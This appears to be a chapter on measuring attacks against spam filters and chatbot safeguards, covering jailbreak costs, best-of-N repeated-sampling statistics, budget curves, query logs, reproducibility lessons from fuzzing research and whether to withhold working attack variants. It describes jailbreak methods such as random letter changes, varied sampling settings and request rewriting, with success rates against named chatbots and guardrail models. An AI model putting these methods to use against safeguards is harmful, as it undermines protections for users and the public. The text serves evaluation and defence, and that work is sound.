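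Money is the natural unit for reporting what an attack costs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of several chatbots. They counted a combination as a success if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as cyberattacks. They found 63 successes for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each.

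Timm and colleagues found no successes against two other chatbots, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report a statistical lower bound on the cost of a success. Dividing 3 by the number of tries shows roughly how such a bound works. If 1,000 tries produce no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 333. If each try cost a dollar, the evaluator could report that a success costs more than about $333, but not that the attack is impossible.

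These dollar figures are for random search and don't include the cost of skilled labor. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 (77%) succeeded against Grok 4.5 and 231 out of 500 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random choice. A sender with an expert's help would need far fewer tries, but a fair cost estimate would include the expert's time.

Even when the claim specifies a limit, running the search past that limit is a good idea, because the log then gives the rate at the claimed limit and at larger ones. This works for random sampling and for searches that choose each step regardless of how many remain. A genetic search that plans 20 rounds in advance might use its queries differently if it had only two rounds, so it needs a separate run for each budget.

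### The best of 392 replies

Chouldechova and colleagues criticize the comparison of 89% with 31%, which set the best of 392 replies against a single reply. The newer jailbreaking method, by Huang and colleagues, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a chatbot picks its words. They collected eight replies with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392.

The older method searched for a better wording over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues collected only one reply, to the final wording. A 1% chance of a harmful reply per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one over 392 independent attempts, so the newer method could have reached a high success rate even if none of its settings made a harmful reply more likely.

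The older method's 500 steps also took computing time, so it did not necessarily use less in total. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a more even comparison, which scores the older method by the best result from 392 of the wordings it produced during those steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of sending the unaltered request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest chatbots in that study, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same unaltered requests 50 times, at a setting that makes replies highly random, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most of the other published methods had scored below 60% on this chatbot.

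The 83% and the 88% come from different judge models, so the five-point gap doesn't measure how much the best method adds. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies, in which case repetition could account for most of the best method's apparent advantage over the baseline. In a filter test, the no-change control guards against crediting the search with gains that come from repetition, provided the control gets as many queries as the search.

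Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A best-of-392 rate and a single-attempt rate fail this condition, no matter how precise the measurements are. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported figure accurately reflects its quantity. This condition can fail when a judge makes more errors on one system than on the other.

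A comparison of two filters is conceptually coherent if both are tested with the same population of starting messages, the same rule for combining attempts, and the same limit in the same unit. Equal numbers of queries are not enough if one search also had a substitute model to test attempts on.

An unfair comparison often can't be corrected afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. If a log lists every query in order, a reader can recalculate the any-flip rate for any smaller budget.

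### How the rate grows with repeated attempts

The calculation with 392 attempts uses the same 1% chance for every request. The chance varies across real messages, which changes how quickly the any-flip rate rises. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that accounts for this variation.

Let $\theta$ be the chance that one random attempt flips a particular message. The chance that $N$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-\theta)^N$. Feng and colleagues assume that $\theta$ varies between messages according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

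$$\frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape, and the Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Averaging the chance of failure over all messages gives

$$\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 \theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+N-1}\,d\theta = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

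because multiplying by $(1-\theta)^N$ only raises the exponent of $(1-\theta)$ by $N$. The expected any-flip rate is 1 minus this, which can also be written as

$$F_{\text{any}}(N) = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor is the share of messages still unflipped after $j$ attempts that stay unflipped after the next one. Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in a simulation, which makes the average chance of a flip 9% per attempt.

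| Attempts per message | Chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Every message has the same 9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

The curve for varying chances flattens because the easy messages flip early and the hard ones remain. The first attempt flips 9% of the messages, but after 100 failures, the next attempt flips only about 0.4% of those that remain. With these values, about 30% of all messages have less than a 1% chance of flipping per attempt, and 12% have less than a 0.1% chance.

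Using the average chance for every message therefore makes a filter look weaker under repeated attempts than it is. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same point about language models that get several tries at a problem. The average overstates the any-flip rate unless there is only one attempt or every message has the same chance.

For large $N$, the share of messages that have not flipped is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many attempts cut that share by about 60%. Reaching 95% would take around 6,600 attempts per message, compared with 1,000 for 89%. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rate approach 100% faster. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula doesn't support it.)

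### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A curve like this could save an evaluator most of the queries if a short test were enough to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Feng and colleagues tried this on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two chatbots and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then used 100 of those attempts to predict the rate at 1,000.

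Using each request's observed success rate to calculate its chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts gives wrong predictions for requests with no observed successes, because their predicted chance is always zero. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% per attempt has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, yet it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues instead look for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best explain the counts for all requests together, so that requests with no successes can still have a small chance. They then start from the measured rate at $n$ attempts and extend it with

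$$F_{\text{any}}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1 - F_{\text{any}}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the estimate of $\alpha$. The predictions missed the true rate by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the obvious method. Those are the figures in the paper's abstract and its main table. Its introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, and the text about one of its graphs gives 1.8 and 9.4, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is large in every version.

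The attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization is the one most like the operators in a filter test. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, its true success rate at 1,000 attempts was 88.6%. The obvious method predicted 67.0%. The Beta method predicted 82.5%, and that 6.1-point error was its largest in the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues note that their remaining errors tend to be underestimates, so a filter's vendor shouldn't treat such a prediction as an upper bound.

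On the first attempt against the same chatbot, random letter changes did worse than a method that adds text written by a specially trained model. The letter changes had overtaken that method by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The trained model did very well on some requests and had almost no chance on others, while the letter changes had a modest chance on most.

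The ranking of two filters could reverse in the same way. A filter with a few very fragile messages will look worse after one attempt than a filter with a slight weakness in every message, but better after 1,000 attempts. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) finds such reversals between defenses when the budget is the permitted size of a change. In some pairs, the defense that does better at the usual limit does worse beyond it.

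### When the formula does not apply

Feng and colleagues tested chatbots, whose replies vary from one attempt to the next, and the published results don't show how well the Beta distribution describes filters. For the chatbots, the distribution fitted the counts acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests succeeded almost always or almost never.

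Messages that never flip are probably common in filter tests. With synonyms alone, none of the toy message's 15 variants passes, so its chance of flipping is exactly zero, which the Beta distribution doesn't allow. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of the messages can't flip, and the curve levels off at $1-\pi$. If 30% of messages can't flip and the rest follow the curve in the table, the rate at 1,000 attempts is 63% instead of 89%. A short test may not distinguish messages that can't flip from messages that rarely do.

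The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that a message's chance of flipping stays the same. Random sampling with replacement meets these assumptions if the filter doesn't change during the test, but a search that learns from its results does not. Plain greedy search on the toy message never finds a flip in its first 11 queries and always finds one on the 12th, so its curve is a single step. After ten queries the message would look safe, and no choice of $\alpha$ would correct that. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and explicitly excludes methods that depend on earlier attempts, including adaptive jailbreaking. For a guided search, the evaluator has to measure the rate at the budget stated in the claim.

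Even for random sampling, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to the messages, filter and operators used to estimate them. New operators or a different month's spam would need a new estimate.

### Reporting a curve

The evaluator can draw the curve from information that the search already records. For each starting message, the log shows how many queries the search had made when it found the flip that reviewers later upheld. The any-flip rate at a budget of $b$ is the share of messages for which that number is $b$ or less. Here is the parcel test reported at five budgets, with 95% Wilson intervals:

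| Queries per message | Messages flipped, of 300 | Any-flip rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 0.3–2.9% |
| 5 | 12 | 4% | 2.3–6.9% |
| 10 | 21 | 7% | 4.6–10.5% |
| 25 | 33 | 11% | 7.9–15.0% |
| 50 | 42 | 14% | 10.5–18.4% |

The rate at 50 queries is 14%, which exceeds the claim's 10% maximum, but a vendor who stopped at 10 queries could have reported 7% and claimed success. The rate is still rising at 50 queries, so 14% is too low an estimate for a customer worried about more persistent senders.

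Each interval applies only to its own row. A message that has flipped by the fifth query also counts as flipped in every later row, so the five rows are not independent evidence. The evaluator can use the paired test to compare two filters at any row, but should choose the row in advance. Picking the row with the biggest difference would exaggerate that difference, just as picking the worst of 20 operators exaggerates that operator's effect.

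If the evaluator tests a fixed number of random variants of every message and doesn't stop at a flip, the same data give a smoother curve. For a message with $s$ flips among $m$ variants, the chance that a random selection of $b$ of them includes at least one flip is

$$1 - \binom{m-s}{b}\Big/\binom{m}{b}$$

If two of a message's 20 variants flip the filter's decision, a random draw of five variants has a 45% chance of including at least one flip. Kazdan and colleagues explain that averaging this probability over the messages gives an unbiased estimate of the curve of success rate against budget, for every budget up to $m$, the number of variants tested per message. Resampling whole messages gives the confidence intervals.

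The curve is a prediction beyond the largest budget tested, and a graph should show that part with a dashed line. Researchers have often fitted a straight line to the points on logarithmic scales and extended it. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points aren't independent or equally precise, and that a straight line may fit only at budgets much larger than those tested. The Beta method avoids these problems when its assumptions hold, and also gives an interval. If the measured rate at 100 attempts is 74%, and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.04, the formula from Feng and colleagues predicts 88% to 91% at 1,000 attempts.

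That range includes only the uncertainty in $\alpha$. If the 74% comes from 159 messages, its Wilson interval is about 67% to 80%, which alone would put the prediction between 87% and 92%. The true uncertainty is wider than either range, even if the Beta distribution is correct.

Testing more messages usually helps more than making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten attempts at each of 1,000 messages. But in a filter test, people must label each extra message, while extra attempts require only queries. When the number of messages is fixed, Kazdan and colleagues recommend giving more attempts to those that have flipped least, because they determine the results at large budgets.

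Some researchers combine the success rate and the budget in one score. Menon and Cheng subtract from each success a penalty that grows with the square of the share of the budget used, up to a maximum of 0.2. They tested two iterative methods on the chatbot Zephyr. The one that has a language model rewrite the request succeeded 60% of the time and scored 48% with the penalty. The one that uses the chatbot's internals succeeded 53% of the time and scored 45% with the penalty.

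Researchers are free to choose the size of the penalty, and their choice can change which method scores higher. With a maximum of 0.5, the same results would give 30% and 33%, reversing the order. The rewriting method's scores were exactly four fifths of its success rates for all three chatbots tested, so every success received the full penalty, and the score doesn't show how early those successes came. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting their score together with the ordinary success rate. A curve would show both how often each method succeeded and how many queries it needed, without requiring a penalty.

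## Writing a report that others can repeat

A customer who reads that a search got 14% of parcel spam past the toy filter may want to check the figure before relying on it. The customer can do this in several ways, and each needs different material from the evaluator.

| Aim | What the checker needs | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | The program, messages, word lists and random seeds, and the same version of the filter | Every decision |
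| Repeat the test independently | A description complete enough for another team to write its own program and draw its own sample | The flip rate, within sampling error |
| Reach the same conclusion with other messages or operators | A claim general enough to cover them, and separate results for each operator | The conclusion, though the rate may differ |

Of the ways to repeat a test, rerunning the original program catches the fewest mistakes. If the evaluator's program sometimes swaps the first letter of a word, which the rules forbid, a rerun will repeat the error. A team that writes its own program from the description probably won't make the same mistake. Suppose that team draws a new sample of 300 messages and finds valid flips for 33 of them, or 11%. The two results agree, because the gap of three percentage points is only slightly more than its standard error. But the interval for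 11% runs from 7.9% to 15.0%, so the second test alone wouldn't show that the filter's rate exceeds the claimed maximum of 10%.

Stating what a second team reused is clearer than using the usual terms, "reproducibility" and "replication", which are confusing. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* reports that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results hold up, swapped its definitions of the two terms in 2020. "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result with the same setup. The guidelines of FSE, a software engineering conference, distinguish between results that another team obtains with some of the authors' materials and results it obtains without them.

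### What happened when researchers repeated fuzzing studies

Fuzzing also searches by altering inputs, but it looks for inputs that crash a program. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on new fuzzing methods and found problems in every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers didn't report the number of runs, which probably means that each evaluation used only one.

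Klees and colleagues then spent more than 50,000 hours of processor time comparing a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a newer version called AFLFast. They usually ran each fuzzer at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time. On one program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, so AFL looked better. But the median over 30 runs was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

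Those runs began with an empty file. When the runs began with a small valid file instead, AFLFast found 24 crashes and AFL found 23. Fuzzing researchers call these files "seeds", but they correspond to starting messages, not to random seeds. The length of the run also mattered. With a third set of files, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24 hours.

The crashes were also hard to count. AFL treats two crashes as different if the inputs take different routes through the program. Klees and colleagues found 57,142 "unique" crashes in one program by this rule, but nine patches fixed them all. An evaluator who counts every message containing "pirze" as a separate weakness makes the same mistake.

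Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked whether later work had improved. They examined 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers they found at leading conferences from 2018 to 2023. About three quarters of the 289 had released their code, but half of the 150 didn't disclose their starting files, 63% used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Some of the tests had little chance of detecting a difference. With three runs per fuzzer, one fuzzer can beat the other in every run and the difference still won't be significant under the usual test, because that result happens by chance 10% of the time.

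Many claimed discoveries also lacked confirmation. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 numbered vulnerabilities from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged only about 43% of them and ignored another 20%. Of the rest, 11% were invalid and 26% were not yet public, as percentages of the full 339.

Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight of the papers and could not fully confirm their claims. Four of the problems they found have close equivalents in a filter test.

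| Problem in the fuzzing study | Equivalent in a filter test |
|---|---|
| MemLock found its claimed crashes in one program only under an artificially low memory limit that the paper did not mention | An unreported threshold or preprocessing step |
| FuzzJIT covered 2–12% less code than a rival, not 16–33% more as published, possibly because the original comparison used an outdated rival | An unrecorded filter version |
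| PolyFuzz's authors had not kept their starting files | Lost starting messages |
| Replacing DARWIN's evolutionary search with random choices made no significant difference | No random baseline |

FuzzJIT had already passed a review that rated its published code "functional", so working code is no guarantee that the published numbers are right.

### Random seeds and repeated runs

Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for each fuzzer. A filter test may need fewer, because a fuzzing run on one program gives a single result, while one run of the parcel test consists of 300 separate searches whose random variation partly averages out. If five runs with different random seeds find 60, 57, 64, 61 and 54 apparent flips, for example, the rate varies only between 18% and 21%. Genetic searches and loops that use a language model may vary more, so the evaluator should try a few runs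 before deciding how many to make.

The evaluator should also decide in advance which run to report as the main result, because choosing the run with 54 flips after seeing the results would overstate the filter's robustness. Combining all five runs would raise the budget to 250 queries per message.

Recording the seed isn't always enough to repeat a run. If a program searches several messages at once and the searches share one stream of random numbers, small differences in timing will change which search gets which number. The program can avoid this by giving each message its own seed, calculated from the main seed and the message's identifier. This also lets someone rerun the search for one message without repeating the other 299.

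### A log of every query

The evaluator should keep a record of every query, and of every variant that the meaning check rejected. One record from the parcel test might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Main search, run 1 |
| Starting message | P-017, query 12 of at most 50 |
| Operators, in order, with strengths | Synonym for word 1, then one swap in word 5 (letters 2 and 3) |
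| Random seed | 17 for the run, 88213 for this message |
| Variant, or its hash | Collect your free parcel pirze today |
| Meaning check | Similarity 0.88, accepted |
| Filter | Version 1, threshold 5, no spelling correction |
| Time | October 1, 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Score and decision | 4, pass |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, so two people can confirm that they have the same variant without showing it to anyone else. Reviewers' labels can go in a second file that uses the same identifiers.

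With these records, a reader can calculate any of the flip rates. For the any-flip rate at ten queries, the reader counts the starting messages that have an upheld flip among their first ten queries. There are 21, so the rate is 21/300, or 7%. Repeating the count for every query budget from 1 to 50 gives the budget curve. Dividing flips by variants gives the per-variant rate, and grouping the records by operator or original decision gives the rate for each group.

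Readers can also use the log to estimate some results at other settings. The random search ignored the scores, so readers can estimate the result at a threshold of 6 by treating variants that scored 5 as passes. They would have to drop starting messages that scored 5, and reviewers would have to read the new flips. The result at a stricter threshold of 4 is harder to estimate, because a search that stopped at a variant scoring 4 would have had to continue. The log doesn't contain those extra queries, so the recalculated rate for these messages is only a minimum. The same problem arises if a reader raises the minimum similarity afterwards.

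*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends confirming that a log contains everything the analysis needs, and says missing context is the most common obstacle. For a filter test, an easy check is to run the search on five messages and ask a colleague to calculate the flip rate from the log alone. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) points out that logs can also show whether an evaluation worked as intended. In the parcel test, for example, a log would show whether the program kept submitting the unaltered message.

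### Filters that change or disappear

Anyone with a copy of a filter can rerun an old test on it, but a hosted filter runs on the vendor's computers, and the vendor may update or withdraw the version that the evaluator tested. Some vendors offer dated versions that stay the same for a while. The evaluator should use one of these if possible, because a name like "latest" can refer to a different model a week later.

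A fixed version name doesn't rule out changes in how a model behaves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It adds that changes in a provider's configuration can be hard to detect from overall results.

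The evaluator can detect changes to the filter by resubmitting a fixed set of reference messages throughout the test. If an update changes 2% of the filter's decisions, 40 randomly chosen messages have a 55% chance of including at least one changed decision, while 150 have a 95% chance. Messages that score near the threshold are especially useful because they can reveal smaller scoring changes. If the toy filter's developers reduced the score for "parcel" from 1 to 0, "Claim your free parcel prize today" would score 7 and stay blocked, but "Claim your free parcel reward today" would drop from 5 to 4 and pass.

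A hosted language model can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of 0, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the filter was updated. The evaluator therefore needs to measure this normal variation first. If the filter did change partway through the test, the evaluator can use the times in the log to separate the results for the two versions.

Once a filter is no longer available, nobody can rerun the search, but others can still recalculate the rates from stored outputs. If the evaluator has also kept the texts, new reviewers can repeat the audit. The evaluator should save the filter's full response, not just "block" or "pass", in case someone later disagrees with how the program interpreted that response.

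### Official guidance

Official guidance on reporting automated evaluations is recent, and little of it was written for filter tests. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2. One of the guide's three main sections covers analyzing and reporting results. The announcement describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST report, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each test question as well as a system's accuracy. A filter test could use the same approach to estimate how easily the filter's decision on each starting message flips.

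In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide that explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, but much of its advice on record-keeping still applies. The Network tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, all relevant settings and the exact version of the code. Each log should have a label showing whether it comes from debugging, development or the final test.

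Its advice on dividing up test items is harder to apply here. It suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune the test and 20–30% for the final result, but calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. With 300 labeled spam messages, this split could leave 60 for the final test. If eight of those flipped, the interval would run from 6.9% to 24.2%, too wide to judge a 10% claim. A random search has few settings to tune, so a small separate tuning set should be enough.

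The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires outside contributors to build their evaluations in Inspect, the institute's free evaluation program, and to use a fixed folder structure that passes automated checks. The standard is for tests of autonomous AI systems, but a common format would also make it easier for others to run a filter test.

The Network also recommends preregistration, which means having the experiments and a draft of the results report reviewed and approved before testing begins. An evaluator can do this by filling in a report form up to the results and having a colleague approve it.

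### A one-page report form

Here is such a form, completed for the parcel test. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For at most 10% of messages, a random search with 50 queries will find a variant that passes the filter but that two readers would still block. Fixed on September 30, 2026. |
| Target | Toy filter, version 1, threshold 5, no spelling correction, tested alone from October 1 to 5, 2026. The search received only decisions. |
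| Starting messages | 350 English parcel-delivery spam messages that one provider's customers reported in September 2026, drawn at random after grouping near-copies. Two people labeled each one under the written spam policy. |
| Exclusions | 10 messages on which the labelers disagreed, and 40 that the filter passed unaltered (12% of the other 340, interval 8.8–15.6%). 300 remained. |
| Operators | Letter swaps and synonyms, at most two changes per message. Full rules and word lists attached. |
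| Meaning check | Minimum similarity 0.80. Rejected 8,800 of 22,000 variants in the main run. |
| Search method | Random. Chooses one or two changes, then the words, and stops at the first flip. |
| Budget | 50 queries per message. 13,200 used in the main run and 81,670 in the whole test. No substitute model. 31 hours of human work, 16 of them labeling and reviewing, none steering the search. |
| Runs | Five, with seeds 17 to 21. Seed 17 chosen beforehand as the main run. Apparent flips: 60, 57, 64, 61, 54. |
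| Re-check | Variant must pass 5 of 5 resubmissions. All 60 flips in the main run did. No-change control: 0 of 100 messages flipped. |
| Audit | Two people read all 60 variants, mixed with 30 unaltered spam messages and 30 genuine notices, without seeing the filter's decisions. Both blocked 42 variants, both passed 13, and they disagreed on 5, which count as rejected. Both blocked 29 of the 30 unaltered spam messages. |
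| Any-flip rate | 42 of 300, or 14% (interval 10.5–18.4%). At 10 queries, 7% (4.6–10.5%). |
| Control set | 100 genuine delivery notices. The filter blocked 4 unaltered. The same search found a blocked variant for 2 of the other 96, or 2.1% (0.6–7.3%). |
| Filter changes | 150 reference messages, resubmitted daily. No scores changed. |
| Conclusion and limits | The filter fails the claim. The search did not resume for the 18 messages whose flips the reviewers rejected, so 14% may be slightly low. |

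A second table gives the flips in the main run by operator.

| Changes in the variant | Apparent flips | Upheld | Share of 300 messages | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter swaps only | 26 | 24 | 8.0% | 5.4–11.6% |
| Synonyms only | 20 | 8 | 2.7% | 1.4–5.2% |
| One of each | 14 | 10 | 3.3% | 1.8–6.0% |

Because the search stopped at the first flip, these rates don't measure how often each operator would flip a message on its own. A message that flipped because of a letter swap might also have flipped because of a synonym if the search had continued. Measuring each operator alone would take separate runs.

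The total of 81,670 queries is much higher than the 23,100 in the earlier budget because it includes four more runs (52,920 queries), the control set (4,860), the reference messages (750) and the 40 spam messages that got past the filter unaltered.

### A poor summary of the same test

A vendor could describe this test as follows:

> We ran an automated test of our filter on 13,200 altered spam messages. Only 0.3% got through, and experts reviewed each one. The filter is highly robust to typos and synonyms.

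The numbers are correct, since 42 valid flips among 13,200 variants is 0.3%. But a reader can't tell that all the variants came from 300 messages, or that the search found a way past the filter for 42 of them. The percentage is low partly because the search stops at a message's first flip, which gives extra weight to messages the filter handled well.

The summary also leaves out the query limit, the number of changes allowed per message, and the filter's version and threshold. Without these, nobody could repeat the test or compare the result with another filter's. "Experts reviewed every success" could mean that they upheld all of the flips or hardly any. The summary also omits whether the filter blocks misspelled messages from real couriers, and that it missed 12% of the spam before anyone altered it.

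### Withholding material

A complete test log includes messages known to get past the filter. Publishing them would probably do little harm if the filter blocks parcel spam, but if it blocks dangerous requests, the log could directly help people evade it.

Bassani and Sanchez, who tested guardrail models with typing errors and other changes, withheld their research materials for this reason. They say they may share them once the research community has "substantially addressed" the weaknesses. They have good reason to be cautious, because people had already downloaded the most popular of these models more than a million times, and its developer can't update all those copies.

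Bassani and Sanchez describe the typing-error operators in words and name the software that picked out the keywords, so another team could build a similar test, but checking the original would be much harder. The conference's checklist asked whether they had reported model sizes, the total computing budget and the computers used. They answered yes, but pointed only to a table of model sizes. When asked whether they had reported the settings of existing software packages, they answered no and explained that they had used the defaults, which can change between versions. Publishing the computing budget and the software versions would not have helped anyone evade a filter.

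Publishing each model's decision on every numbered prompt, without the altered text, would also have let readers calculate exact flip rates instead of the wide ranges that the published totals allow.

Evaluators can choose from several options between publishing everything and publishing only totals.

| Option | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the operators but withhold the variants | An independent repeat of the test | Others can't check the original flips |
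| Publish decisions by message number | Recalculating rates and comparing filters message by message | Others can't check whether the meaning changed |
| Publish hashes of the variants | Proof that nobody has changed the stored variants since | Outsiders may be able to guess the text |
| Give vetted reviewers full access | A check of everything, including the human audit | Other readers have to trust the reviewers |
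| Notify the filter's developer before publication | Time to fix the weakness | The developer may fix only the examples it receives |

Hashing a text does not always keep it secret. The two operators used to compare search methods produce only 79 variants of the toy message, so anyone with the message and the operators could hash all 79 and see which hashes match. Adding a long secret value to each text before hashing prevents this, and the evaluator can later give that value to a reviewer.

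Among other problems, Schloegel and colleagues found a fuzzing paper that claimed seven vulnerabilities in current web browser engines, although the engines' developers had rejected all seven, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. Reviewers could have discovered this if they had been able to read the bug reports. Schloegel and colleagues assume that the submitted version hid the report numbers to keep its authors anonymous, which would have prevented reviewers from looking up the reports. They suggest filing such reports anonymously so that reviewers can read them.

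Prior notice works best with a fixed publication date. Bassani and Sanchez set a condition with no date, and nobody in particular is responsible for deciding when it has been met. In the parcel test, the evaluator could publish the form and the decisions immediately and give the vendor 21 of the 42 working variants, with a month to respond. Testing the updated filter on the other 21 would show whether the vendor had fixed more than the examples it was given.
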